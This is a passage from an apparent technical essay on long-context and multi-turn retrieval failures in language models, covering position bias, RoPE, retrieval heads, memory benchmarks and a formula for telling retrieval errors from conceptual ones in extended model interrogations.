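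There is only weak evidence that sinks are why models use the start of a text well. Behera and colleagues found that Transformers with more attention on the first tokens also had a larger advantage at the start, but these models differed in size, and the team completed no valid test that blocked the sinks. *Softpick* replaced softmax with a function that produces no sinks, and its models were no better at finding a hidden passkey. In a chatbot, the first tokens usually belong to the hidden instructions, so surplus attention there wouldn't help the model use the principle from turn 3.

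### Why nearby text has an advantage

Most current models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE splits the list of numbers that represents a token into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others very slowly. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles affects the score, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are.

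The fastest pair completes a full rotation about every six tokens. Over thousands of tokens, it rotates so many times that its angle no longer consistently indicates distance. For a typical setting with 64 pairs, *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* calculates that about 53 still carry a consistent signal at a distance of 100 tokens and about 30 at 32,000. The same formula gives about 34 for the 11,200 tokens between turn 17 and turn 45. The model therefore has fewer reliable pairs for matching the cork question to the qualification than if the two were side by side.

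Chowdhury removed RoPE from untrained models and found that this made almost no difference. Rotating random numbers only produces other random numbers, so these models have no learned match for distance to weaken. In the trained networks of Wu and colleagues, RoPE did reduce the advantage of early items, though less than an encoding that directly lowers attention scores as distance grows.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combined the causal mask, residual connections and position encodings in one theory. They estimated from each trained model how strongly its layers mix in new information, predicted each token's influence and compared the predictions with measurements. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average mismatch was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections. This is strong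 evidence that these components affect how much influence each token has in trained models. It can't show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture, because the mixing strengths come from training.

### Long distances are rare in training

A text of L tokens contains L − i pairs of tokens at distance i, so a text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 neighboring pairs but only one pair that spans its whole length. Even if every training text filled the window, only a quarter of the pairs would be at least half a window apart. Many texts are shorter, so long distances are rarer still. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, examined a widely used training collection with its texts cut to 2,048 tokens. Distances of 1,024 or more made up less than 20% of the total, and those of 1,536 or more less than 5%. Distances that rarely occur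 have almost no effect on what the model learns, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also argues.

An and colleagues tested whether models handle a distance between tokens better when it appears more often in training. They trained two small models from scratch, one on texts of up to about 2,000 tokens and the other on texts of up to about 4,000, and regularly checked the longest text in which each could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer texts reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But the difference disappeared when the team compared the models by how often a given distance had appeared in their training. Both could handle 1,280 tokens once that distance had appeared about 100 billion times.

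Among 13 other open models, most failures occurred when the hidden numbers were in the first third of the text, farthest from the question. This matches Veseli and colleagues' finding that accuracy on information at the start of a text drops once the text fills more than half the context window.

Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell even with all the filler masked. Dilution can't explain this loss, because masking makes n small again in the formula. The loss does fit the explanation based on rare distances, because masking doesn't shorten the distance between the evidence and the question. The fading of RoPE's signal predicts the same loss, and so does Liu's objection that such gaps never occur in training. But distance can't be the only cause, because blank space in front of both the evidence and the question also lowered accuracy without changing the distance between them.

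### A few heads do most of the copying

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) located the heads responsible for retrieval. They ran about 600 needle tests on each of several open models and tracked what every head attended to while the model wrote its answer. They counted a head as copying a token when the token it attended to most was in the needle and was also the token the model wrote next. Only 3% to 6% of the heads copied at least a tenth of the needle, and most of the others never copied any of it.

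The team then disabled about 50 of these "retrieval heads", roughly 5% of all heads, and every model's needle score dropped below 50 out of 100. Disabling the same number of random heads did much less damage. With some of the retrieval heads disabled, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. With all of them disabled, it still wrote fluent sentences but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge.

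Even with every head working, models sometimes made up an answer. In those cases the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink, which looks like a search that found nothing. In other failures the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage, which looks like interference.

*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with a stricter comparison. Disabling 16 retrieval heads, out of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, lowered its score on RULER-style tasks of 32,000 tokens from 82.5 to 54.4. Disabling 16 random heads from the same layers gave a median score of 79.3. Disabling 64 retrieval heads lowered the score to 7.1, but disabling 64 random ones also lowered it to 48.2, so part of that damage comes simply from removing so many heads.

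Their study also shows that these heads mostly match words in the question with the same words in the context, which is why they can miss evidence worded differently. On variable tracking, where each statement leads to the next, the heads found the statement containing the number in the question but not the later ones. Llama scored 60.8 with 128,000 tokens of text, and 98.8 when the team put all five statements of each chain into a selection of about 2,000 tokens. The model could follow the chain, and had failed on the longer text because it didn't find every statement.

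The cork question poses a similar problem. An attention head that matches words may link the phrase "your principle, as qualified" more strongly to the turn that states the principle than to the turn that limits it.

### Changing the model instead of the text

Measurements of attention show only that it goes along with accuracy. Better evidence comes from experiments that change how a model handles position and leave the text alone. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, a different team from the one that built RULER, did this with the twenty-passage test. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, first confirmed that a small model called Vicuna-7B gave more attention to passages at both ends, even after they had shuffled the passages. They then assumed that

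attention = relevance + position bias

One way to estimate the positional bias in a model's attention is to put the same dummy passage at each position and record how much attention it receives. Subtracting that amount from the attention a real passage receives at the same position gives an estimate of the passage's relevance.

When the right passage was in the middle of twenty, the model's original attention ranked it in the top three only 20.5% of the time, not far above the 15% expected by chance. Subtracting the position bias raised this to 68.3%. The model had distinguished the right passage from the others, but the position bias had hidden the difference. Correcting the attention while the model was writing raised accuracy by up to 15 points.

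Changes to position encodings have similar effects. Without retraining, An and colleagues made models treat long distances between tokens as shorter ones that were common in training. This raised scores on the test with four hidden numbers by an average of 18 points across seven models. The same method was less reliable in the later comparison in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, where it raised the average score of three models and slightly lowered that of a fourth.

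Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling*, shrank distances by a different factor in each layer, choosing the factors by automatic search. When Vicuna-7B looked up identifiers in a list, the accuracy gap between its best and worst positions narrowed from 23.6 points to 11.6. Using the same factor in every layer produced most of the improvement in average accuracy, so the main benefit seems to come from shorter distances rather than from choosing a factor for each layer.

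*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* presents a method that adjusts positional distances according to the question. The model reads the text once, and a few of its attention heads rank the sentences by relevance. On a second reading, less relevant text adds less distance, which brings the relevant sentences closer to the question without deleting or moving anything. Average accuracy rose by 2.4 to 8.9 points in four small models. The gains were largest on NoLiMa, while accuracy on conventional question answering hardly changed.

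These experiments show that attention and distance cause some of the errors, since nothing else in the input changed, but the remaining errors may have other causes. The experiments also used small open models, because outsiders can't alter the attention of GPT-6 Astra or Claude. No one knows how much each cause contributes to the position effect that remains in large commercial models.

### Why written reasoning may help

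A model that reasons in writing can change its own context. If it begins its response to the cork question by restating the qualification from turn 17, there is now a copy a few dozen tokens from the answer, while the original is 11,200 tokens away. The copy is also close to the question, and distances this short are very common in training. This may partly explain why thinking models are nearly unaffected by position in short texts.

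Retrieval heads seem to contribute to these effects. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on exam questions and math problems, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Disabling the model's retrieval heads barely changed its accuracy when it answered at once, but lowered it considerably when it reasoned first. In the second case, the model missed information in the question and made up replacements.

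Copying helps only if the model first finds the statement. Bansal and colleagues prove that the attention a reasoning token gives to the evidence limits how much of that evidence the token can carry. They tested small Qwen3 models on finding one faulty line in a program or one faulty entry in a bank's transaction log. Reasoning improved accuracy in short texts, but the benefit nearly vanished in long ones. A few rounds of extra training on the same text, which changed only how the model searches it, helped more than spending the same amount of computing on reasoning.

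Reasoning can still improve the search, because every sentence the model writes adds new words for its attention heads to match. For example, a sentence about whether water can get under the plug resembles turn 17 far more than the examiner's question did. But if the model starts by comparing the densities of cork and water, it may never search for turn 17.

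## Does a conversation behave like a long document?

In one respect it does, since the transcript gets longer with every turn. If the hidden instructions take up h tokens, the average question q and the average reply a, the context before reply n contains this many tokens:

L(n) = h + (n − 1)(q + a) + q

At turn 45 of the buoyancy interrogation, the transcript is about 17,700 tokens long, plus the hidden instructions. If each reply ran to 1,000 tokens instead of 320, it would be about 47,600. The replies account for most of the length, so the model is mostly reading its own text. This is unusual for a long document, since a model answering questions about a report, for example, reads text that someone else wrote.

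### Instructions revealed piece by piece

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested whether it matters if a model gets its instructions all at once or over several messages. It used 600 instructions from six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school math problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents. In one math problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably get three.

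All fifteen models scored lower when the instructions came in pieces, by an average of 39%. As a control, the team put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. The models then kept 95.1% of their original scores, so splitting and rewording the instructions had removed little important information. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, scored as follows on a scale of 0 to 100.

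| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Math | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The team ran every conversation ten times to find out whether the models had become less able or just more erratic. They defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score of the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points, and an examiner who holds a conversation once sees only one of these runs. GPT-4o still had a gap of about 30 points when the deliberate randomness was turned off in both the model and the simulated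 user.

### Why length explains little of the loss

Most of these conversations are short. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) repeated the math task with five small models, and the conversations averaged about five turns and 975 to 1,905 tokens. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when their instructions came in only two messages.

Levy and colleagues saw older models lose accuracy within 3,000 tokens, so length could still account for part of the loss. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied position bias, tested this more directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. Newer models still showed a loss, of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5. The team then reran finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged but each of the model's earlier replies replaced with the word "Acknowledged". In 264 of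 the conversations, they also tried repeating that word until the replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 6.9 points with the short replacement and by 6.8 with the long one, so the content of the old replies had lowered the scores, and their length made no visible difference. However, the team matched the lengths in words, so the token counts differed.

The distance between an old reply and the final question didn't matter much either. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, the team replaced one reply at a time. The effect of each replacement on the final score had almost no correlation with how far back the reply was (−0.005).

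The summary task is the exception. Its documents run to tens of thousands of tokens, and its results do show a position effect. The user added new documents at each turn and asked for an updated summary. In the summaries from turn eight, 20% of the citations went to documents from that turn and only 8% to documents from turn two or three. So models can make less use of the middle of a conversation, as they do with a document, at least when the conversation is long.

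### What causes the loss?

Laban and Hayashi attribute low scores to early guesses. In the code and math tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of a conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. That comparison alone doesn't prove much, since the problems that lead models to answer early may also be harder.

Another of their experiments is more convincing. The user repeated all the pieces in one final message, but the model's earlier attempts were still in the context. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.6 this way, compared with 59.1 without the repetition and 90.9 when it got the same list in a fresh conversation. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by about 14 points, even though the final message contained all the facts.

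Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean. They write the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, as a sum over the user's possible intentions I:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The first factor is how well the model carries out a request it has understood, and the second is how well it works out what the request is. The paper argues that conversation harms only the second. GPT-5.2's average score on four of the tasks fell from about 91 to 48.5 (the paper prints 92.7 for the higher figure, but the four scores average 91.1). When a second model rewrote the whole conversation as one complete request and passed on only that, the score rose to 72.6.

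They also tried a memory tool that looks up what the user said earlier. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, while rewriting the request raised it to 73.9. Since the tool helped so little, forgotten facts were probably not the main problem. Rewriting clarifies what the user wants, but it also means the answering model no longer sees its own earlier replies. One rule the system generated for rewriting was to use details "provided exclusively by the user". The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from clarifying the request and how much came from removing the old replies.

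Chen and colleagues closed most of the gap in this test by training. They first taught small models to wait, or to ask for whatever was missing. They then trained each model to answer at the end of a conversation as it would if it had received all the pieces in one message. On the math task, Llama-3.1-8B's score in conversation rose from 44.7 to 71.7, close to the 71.5 it had scored on single messages before training. Learning to wait accounted for about 11 of the 27 points gained. All five models ended up at 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores. Liu and colleagues argue that better training can't close the gap, because users leave out information the model needs. That may be true of real users, but in this test the user has stated everything by the last message.

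The training used the model's own single-message answers as its target, so these models could already solve the problems, which is why Chen and colleagues call the gap behavioral. If a model fails in a long interrogation but succeeds in a fresh, short conversation, the examiner can rule out a conceptual failure but can't conclude that length was the cause. The cause could also be the way the examiner presented the facts, or something the model said earlier.

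### How much of this applies to an interrogation?

Laban and Hayashi also tried a seventh task, translating a German document that the user supplied two sentences at a time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse than when they got the whole document at once. Each message could be translated on its own, so a mistake in an early translation was unlikely to affect later ones.

Most questions in an interrogation are complete in the same way. When the examiner asks about the cork plug at turn 45, the model has every fact it needs, and no later message will change the task. The 39% drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy a model loses in an interrogation. It becomes more relevant if the examiner reveals the facts of a case in steps, for example by asking whether a cork plug will rise, then mentioning that it sits in a drain, and then that there is air in the pipe below. The model has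 already given an answer by the time it gets the decisive fact.

Splitting a factual question across messages seems to do less harm than splitting a programming task. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models on 750 questions that each require several facts, such as one about a film identified only by its director's other work. When the clues came one per message and the models had to answer from training, their average score fell from 23.0 to 19.0, a loss of 17%. When a search program supplied documents at every turn, the loss was 11.7%.

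Real follow-up questions come closer to an interrogation. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions that patients asked in medical discussions, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku's dropped by 25 points. A drop this early can hardly be due to length. It may not be due to the conversation either, because the third question could be harder than the first.

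### The model's own errors stay in view

A model's wrong statement stays in the context for the rest of the interrogation. Suppose that at turn 20 the model says that anything lighter than water must rise. When the cork question comes at turn 45, that statement is both nearer to the question and more similar to it than the qualification from turn 17 is. If the model repeats the statement, it has retrieved something it said earlier accurately, but it has retrieved the wrong statement.

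Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for this in 150 logged chats between real users and ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.2 write new replies at 729 points, with the logged replies in its context as if they were its own. Another model then checked the new replies for anything wrongly carried over from earlier in the chat. It flagged 14.3% of the replies, and at least one reply in 39.3% of the chats. In one example, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug.

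To rule out length as the cause, the team replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the affected replies again. The errors disappeared in all 96 retested cases. This is not very surprising, because removing the old replies left nothing to carry over, but it does show that the errors came from those replies and not from the model's general habits. In one rerun, GPT-5.2 apologized for the filler: "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

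Removing a model's old replies helps on some tasks but hurts on others, though. Li and colleagues found that it raised the average score by only 2.7 points across all their conversations. Scores rose by 22.3 points when the model had to call software tools but fell by 13.3 points when it had to write code, probably because a first draft is useful to build on. On the tasks with a clear right answer, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a rerun can give a different result even when nothing else changes. In a check on 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, however, removing the replies raised the score by 35.8 points more than rerunning the last turn with the history unchanged.

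Repeated errors in a conversation may not be independent evidence of a misconception. If the model makes the same mistake at turns 20, 31 and 45, the second and third mistakes may be copies of the first, in which case the examiner has one piece of evidence instead of three.

### Revised positions and words such as "that"

Reports and articles usually contain only the final version of a claim, while a transcript also keeps the earlier versions. After turn 17, the buoyancy transcript contains both the unqualified principle and the qualified one, and nothing marks the first as out of date. In the chats Huang and colleagues studied, the most common type of carry-over was the model sticking to an earlier reply after the user had corrected it or asked for something else.

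Some memory software handles revisions by deleting the old version. *MoM* (2026) describes a system that compares similar statements from different dates and uses a model to check whether they give different values for the same thing. If they do, the system drops the earlier one. This works for facts that have one current value, such as a home address. It would work badly for an argument, where the later statement often depends on the earlier one. The qualification about the block on the tank floor limits Archimedes' principle without replacing it, so a system that kept only the newer statement would lose the principle.

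Conversations also rely on words such as "that" and "it", whose meaning depends on earlier turns. Handa and Azad's later clues refer back to "that person" or "that film". When the search program used only the latest message, answer quality fell by 16.3%, compared with 11.7% when it used all the user's messages so far. A model that reads the whole transcript has the information to interpret such words but can still get them wrong. If the examiner asks "Does that still hold in salt water?", "that" could refer to the principle, the qualification or the model's last remark about submarines. If the model picks the wrong one, its answer may be correct but address a different question from the one the examiner asked.

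### Memory tests on realistic chats

Several tests measure how well systems remember long chat histories. *MemOnce* (2026), a paper on a memory system, describes LoCoMo as ten everyday dialogues of about 30 sessions each. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 115,000 tokens. A buoyancy interrogation of that length would have nearly 290 turns. Some answers are in a single session, while others require the system to combine several sessions or use the latest version of a fact that has changed. For 30 questions, the history contains no answer and the system should decline to give one.

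The best overall scores are between 95% and 96%. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) reports that the author's own system answered 479 and 475 of 500 questions correctly in two runs, and cites a published score of 478 for a rival, Chronos. On updated facts, his system got 69 or 70 of 72 questions right, depending on the wording of the grading instructions. Differences this small mean little, because the same grading model changed three verdicts when it judged the same answers a second time. He also developed the system on these 500 questions, and it showed no clear gain on LoCoMo.

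Most other systems do worse, and some kinds of question are much harder for them than others. The next table shows results for one system from *Eywa* (2026) and four from *MemReader* (2026). The papers used different setups, so comparing the columns is safer than comparing the rows.

| System | What the user said | What the model said | Updated facts | Several sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eywa | 100.0% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 84.2% |
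| Memobase | 92.9% | 23.2% | 89.7% | 66.9% |
| Zep | 92.9% | 75.0% | 74.4% | 47.4% |
| Mem0 | 82.9% | 26.8% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
| MIRIX | 72.9% | 63.6% | 52.6% | 30.1% |

All five systems did better on updated facts than on questions that span several sessions. *Cognis* (2026) reports the same order for another system, which scored 92.3% on updated facts and 86.5% on multi-session questions. The second column may matter more to an examiner, because the most important statements in an interrogation are the model's own. All five systems were worse at recalling what the model had said than what the user had said, and two got only about a quarter of the questions about the model's statements right. The systems' designers presumably expected users to want an assistant that remembers their preferences.

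These scores measure software that selects parts of the history and shows only those to a model. They don't show how well the model would do if it read everything, which Chroma's comparison of full and shortened chat histories measures better. *Eywa* lists the causes of its 59 errors. In 51 of them, the software had never stored the fact, had failed to find it or had dropped it before the model saw it. Another seven required the system to combine several memories. In the remaining case, the model had the evidence but didn't use it.

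Chanhnourack traces one such failure. A user asks "How many different doctors did I visit?" The answer is three, and those doctors are mentioned in three of the 45 sessions. A simpler system gave its model ten sessions, none of which were those three, and the model replied that the history contained no doctor visits. The relevant sessions were never in the model's context, although the reply alone suggests that the model overlooked something.

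Newer tests are longer or ask for more than recall. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) mentions one, BEAM, that extends to 10 million tokens, and adds its own test of whether a model acts on the latest value of a fact rather than just stating it. *UTILMEM* (2026) asks for advice that draws on many sessions, in settings such as tutoring and financial planning. Systems that did well on factual recall did substantially worse when they had to combine information from several sessions amid irrelevant material. *MemOps* (2026) objects that earlier tests measure updates only through the final answer, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the system failed to record the change or recorded it but didn't use it.

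### When the context differs from the transcript

Some ordinary chat products also keep statements from the model by dropping the oldest turns. If a product sends only the last 10,000 tokens, the model at turn 45 receives turns 20 to 44, which include neither the principle nor its qualification. Strictly speaking, a wrong answer is then not a retrieval failure, because neither statement was in the context. The model might respond that it can't see any qualification, or it might guess what "as qualified" refers to and answer confidently.

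A gentler method, often called compaction, replaces old turns with a summary. It is available on Anthropic's paid Claude plans. Huang and colleagues, citing developers' documentation from 2026, report that coding tools such as Claude Code also use compaction, and that users can clear or compact the history themselves. A summary of the buoyancy interrogation might accurately include that the model explained Archimedes' principle and discussed a block in a tank, but omit the condition that determines the answer to the cork question.

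Summaries are sometimes harmless or even helpful. In Huang and colleagues' chats, replacing each old reply with one sentence often gave answers as good as those from the full history, or better. But 36.4% of the users' messages needed no earlier turn, so a poor summary could do them little harm. In Liu and colleagues' tests, where the details matter, summarizing the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's code score from 51.4 to 57.1 but lowered its database score from 52.5 to 44.9.

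Some products have the model keep notes in separate files, which it can open again later. This works only if the note contains the right detail and the model opens it when that detail is needed. A note that reads "block on tank floor: no upward push without water underneath" would answer the cork question, but only if the model opens it when the question is about a bath.

A model's hidden reasoning can also disappear from the record. Huang and colleagues note that products may discard it or move it out of the context, and the examiner usually can't see it. At turn 17, the model may have worked out in its reasoning that any object with no water beneath it stays down, including a plug, but written only that the principle doesn't apply to the block. If the software drops the reasoning, the model has to work out the general point again at turn 45. If the examiner then asks how it reached its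 conclusion at turn 17, the model can only reconstruct an explanation from its visible reply. A mismatch between that explanation and the original reasoning isn't evidence that the model misunderstood the physics.

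## When is a transcript long enough for retrieval failures to pass as conceptual ones?

Suppose each question in an interrogation takes 60 tokens and each answer 400, a little more than in the buoyancy example. Fifty turns then take 23,000 tokens. Other material can easily take up more of the context than the conversation. A pasted article of 3,000 words adds 4,000 tokens, and hidden instructions might add 10,000. If the model also reasons for 1,000 tokens before each answer, and the software keeps that reasoning in the context, it adds another 50,000. The context then holds 87,000 tokens, though the examiner still sees only fifty turns on the screen.

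### How long real interrogations are

Published interrogations are much shorter than that. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one model cross-examine another about a factual claim. The examiner asked six or seven questions on average, with a limit of five turns. In *KIEval*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 follow up questions from standard tests for at most five rounds, ending a conversation early if an answer was useless or far off topic. Conversations averaged 3.5 to 5 rounds, depending on the model and test. Kim and colleagues gave models three attempts at each problem, with feedback in between, before asking their follow-up questions.

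Human interrogators have also kept their conversations short. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people had five minutes to work out which of two chat partners was human, and the median game contained eight messages. The longest exchanges are in games. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), Gemini 2.5 took nearly 19 turns on average in one task, close to the maximum, but only about five in a word-guessing game that allowed 40. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of factual dialogues, reports that about 77% of the knowledge-related chats in a collection of real user conversations had two or three turns, and at most 5% had more than five.

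At 460 tokens a turn, five rounds come to 2,300 tokens. The English texts of Li and colleagues were probably about that long, and position made little difference to GPT-5.2 in them. Retrieval failures should therefore be rare in interrogations of large current models that are as short as the published ones.

Five rounds of conversation can still reveal a lot. Yu and colleagues deliberately trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on the answers to a science test. It scored 76.8% on that test, while a version trained without the answers scored 52.8%. But in the follow-up conversations it scored 51.2, and the other version scored 66.3. Some of that gap may reflect damage to its general conversation skills, since its replies also became less relevant. The scoring gives the first of the five rounds 2.2 times the weight of the last, so a model that starts well and then loses track would hardly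 be penalized.

None of these studies shows what happens at turn 50. The evidence for that comes from tests on long texts, and it doesn't establish a single threshold length.

### Why no single length answers the question

The length at which a model starts to fail depends on the surrounding text. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Qwen2.5-7B did only 4 points worse on math problems in the middle of 8,000 tokens of unrelated prose than on problems at the end. When the surrounding text was worked solutions to other problems, the gap at the same length was 86 points. In unrelated prose, a large gap, 29 points, appeared only at 32,000 tokens. At 460 tokens a turn, a transcript reaches 8,000 tokens at about turn 17 and 32,000 at about turn 70.

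DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, had no gap among worked solutions in texts of up to about 60,000 tokens, but it had a 14-point gap among unanswered problems at 8,000 tokens.

The length at which retrieval starts to fail also depends on the question. In texts of about 2,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all of Banerjee and colleagues' direct and indirect questions correctly. In texts of about 48,000 tokens, the length of a 104-turn interrogation, it still got all 16 direct questions right but only 10 of the 16 indirect ones, such as which character can't eat Brandade.

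An examiner who saw only the longer test might mistake this retrieval failure for a conceptual one and conclude that Sonnet 4.5 doesn't know what Brandade is made of, though its answers on the short texts show that it does. Checking the model's memory with a direct question wouldn't correct the mistake, because the model would answer correctly. Sixteen questions give only a rough estimate, but Sonnet 4.5 got at most 12 of the indirect ones right in any longer text.

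### A simple model of failure

A short calculation shows how quickly missed statements add up. Let c be the chance that the model answers correctly once it has found everything it needs, r the chance that it finds any one needed statement, and m the number of statements needed. If the model finds or misses each statement independently, and never gets the answer right without all of them, then

P(wrong) = 1 − c × r^m

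This is the earlier formula for accuracy, extended to several statements and without lucky guesses.

As an illustration, suppose a model has a 90% chance of retrieving each statement it needs (r = 0.90) and a 95% chance of answering correctly once it has them all (c = 0.95). If a question needs four statements, the chance of finding all four is 0.90⁴, or about 66%, and the chance of a right answer is 0.95 × 0.66, or about 62%. The model therefore fails about 38% of such questions. With perfect retrieval it would fail 5%, so retrieval failures account for about 33 of the 38 percentage points. To the examiner, the model appears to get more than a third of the subject wrong.

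Retrieval failures outnumber conceptual ones when the first of these quantities is larger than the second:

c × (1 − r^m) > 1 − c

Rearranging this gives the crossover:

r^m < (2c − 1) / c

When c = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.947, so most failures are retrieval failures if the model finds everything it needs less than 94.7% of the time. When c = 0.70, the threshold is 57.1%. If c is 0.5 or less, retrieval failures can never be in the majority, because the model fails at least half the questions for conceptual reasons.

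The next table gives the crossover for a single statement. Most failures are retrieval failures if the model's chance of finding each statement is below the figure shown.

| Chance of a right answer when everything is found | One statement needed | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 94.7% | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| 85% | 82.4% | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 70% | 57.1% | 75.6% | 86.9% |

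The better a model understands the subject, the fewer statements it has to miss before retrieval failures cause most of its errors. Answering the cork question requires retrieving two statements. If a model would answer 95% of such questions correctly in a short context, missing one statement in 37 is enough to make most of its errors retrieval failures. A model that would answer 70% correctly would have to miss about one in four.

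Sometimes the model misses a statement but would have answered wrongly even with everything supplied in a short context. The calculation therefore counts these cases as conceptual failures. Counting them as retrieval failures instead raises the crossover from 57.1% to 76.9% for the weaker model, but only from 94.7% to 95.2% for the stronger one.

### What the formula leaves out

The assumption that matters most is that the model never answers correctly without the statements. In fact it often can, as DeepSeek V4 Flash did on 70% of the questions in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. If g is again the chance of a right answer without the evidence, the points lost to retrieval become

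(c − g) × (1 − r^m)

With g at 70% and the other numbers as before, retrieval failures lower the score by about 9 points instead of 33. They are then in the majority only if the model misses something on more than 20% of questions, instead of 5.3%. For a question that depends on a qualification missing from the textbook version, g may be close to zero, and the formula then needs no correction.

A model's misses are also probably not independent. If two needed statements are next to each other, the model may find both or neither. With four statements and a 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all four ranges from 60% to 90%, depending on how the misses overlap. The model would then fail between 14.5% and 43% of the questions, so the 38% figure is near the top of the range.

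Some statements are also more likely to be found than others. When Banerjee and colleagues put both halves of an argument in the text, GPT-4o cited the line about the person 71.3% of the time and the line about the food 20.9%. For o3-mini, an older reasoning model, the figures were 54.9% and 88.4%. The formula can account for this by multiplying the separate chances, but an examiner who tests retrieval with a single statement could badly misjudge the chance of finding the others.

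Missing citations can exaggerate the problem, though, because a model may not need a line if it already has the information in it. Averaged over all the models in that test, 76.2% of answers were right, but only 49.9% were right and cited both lines. An examiner may likewise think a question needs four statements when the model can answer it with two.

Finally, the formula has no term for length failures. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly in a short context but 85% at turn 50, even when it finds every statement. The formula then counts all 15 points of error as conceptual, although 10 of them would disappear in a fresh conversation.

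### Where tests first found losses

The next table lists the shortest text, in tokens, at which each test showed a loss of at least ten points. Each loss is measured against the shortest text in the same test or, for the math problems in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, against the same problem at the end of the text. Both figures for Qwen2.5-7B and those for similar text in large open models come from that paper. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o come from Du and colleagues, the one for GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and the rest from Banerjee and colleagues. "No figure" means none of these sources measured the effect at different lengths.

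| Kind of model | One statement needed | Several statements needed | Similar text competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | about 5,000 (Nemotron 3.5 Lightning); 32,000 (Qwen2.5-7B) | by 7,500 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8,000 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Large open | about 72,000 (GLM-5.2) | no figure | 8,000 among unanswered problems (four models); 32,000 among solved ones (MiMo-V2.5-Pro) |
| Leading closed, without thinking | about 96,000 (GPT-4.1) | none by 30,000 (GPT-4o) | no figure |
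| Leading closed, with thinking | none by 240,000 (GPT-5) | none by 240,000 (GPT-5) | 512,000 to 1 million (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

A 50-turn interrogation of 23,000 tokens is long enough for small open models to show losses in every column. Large open models show losses only when the context contains similar, competing text, and the closed models show none. If pasted text, hidden instructions and retained reasoning bring the context to 87,000 tokens, GLM-5.2 would also be past the length at which it began to lose single statements. GPT-5.6 Sol's first large loss comes after turn 1,100.

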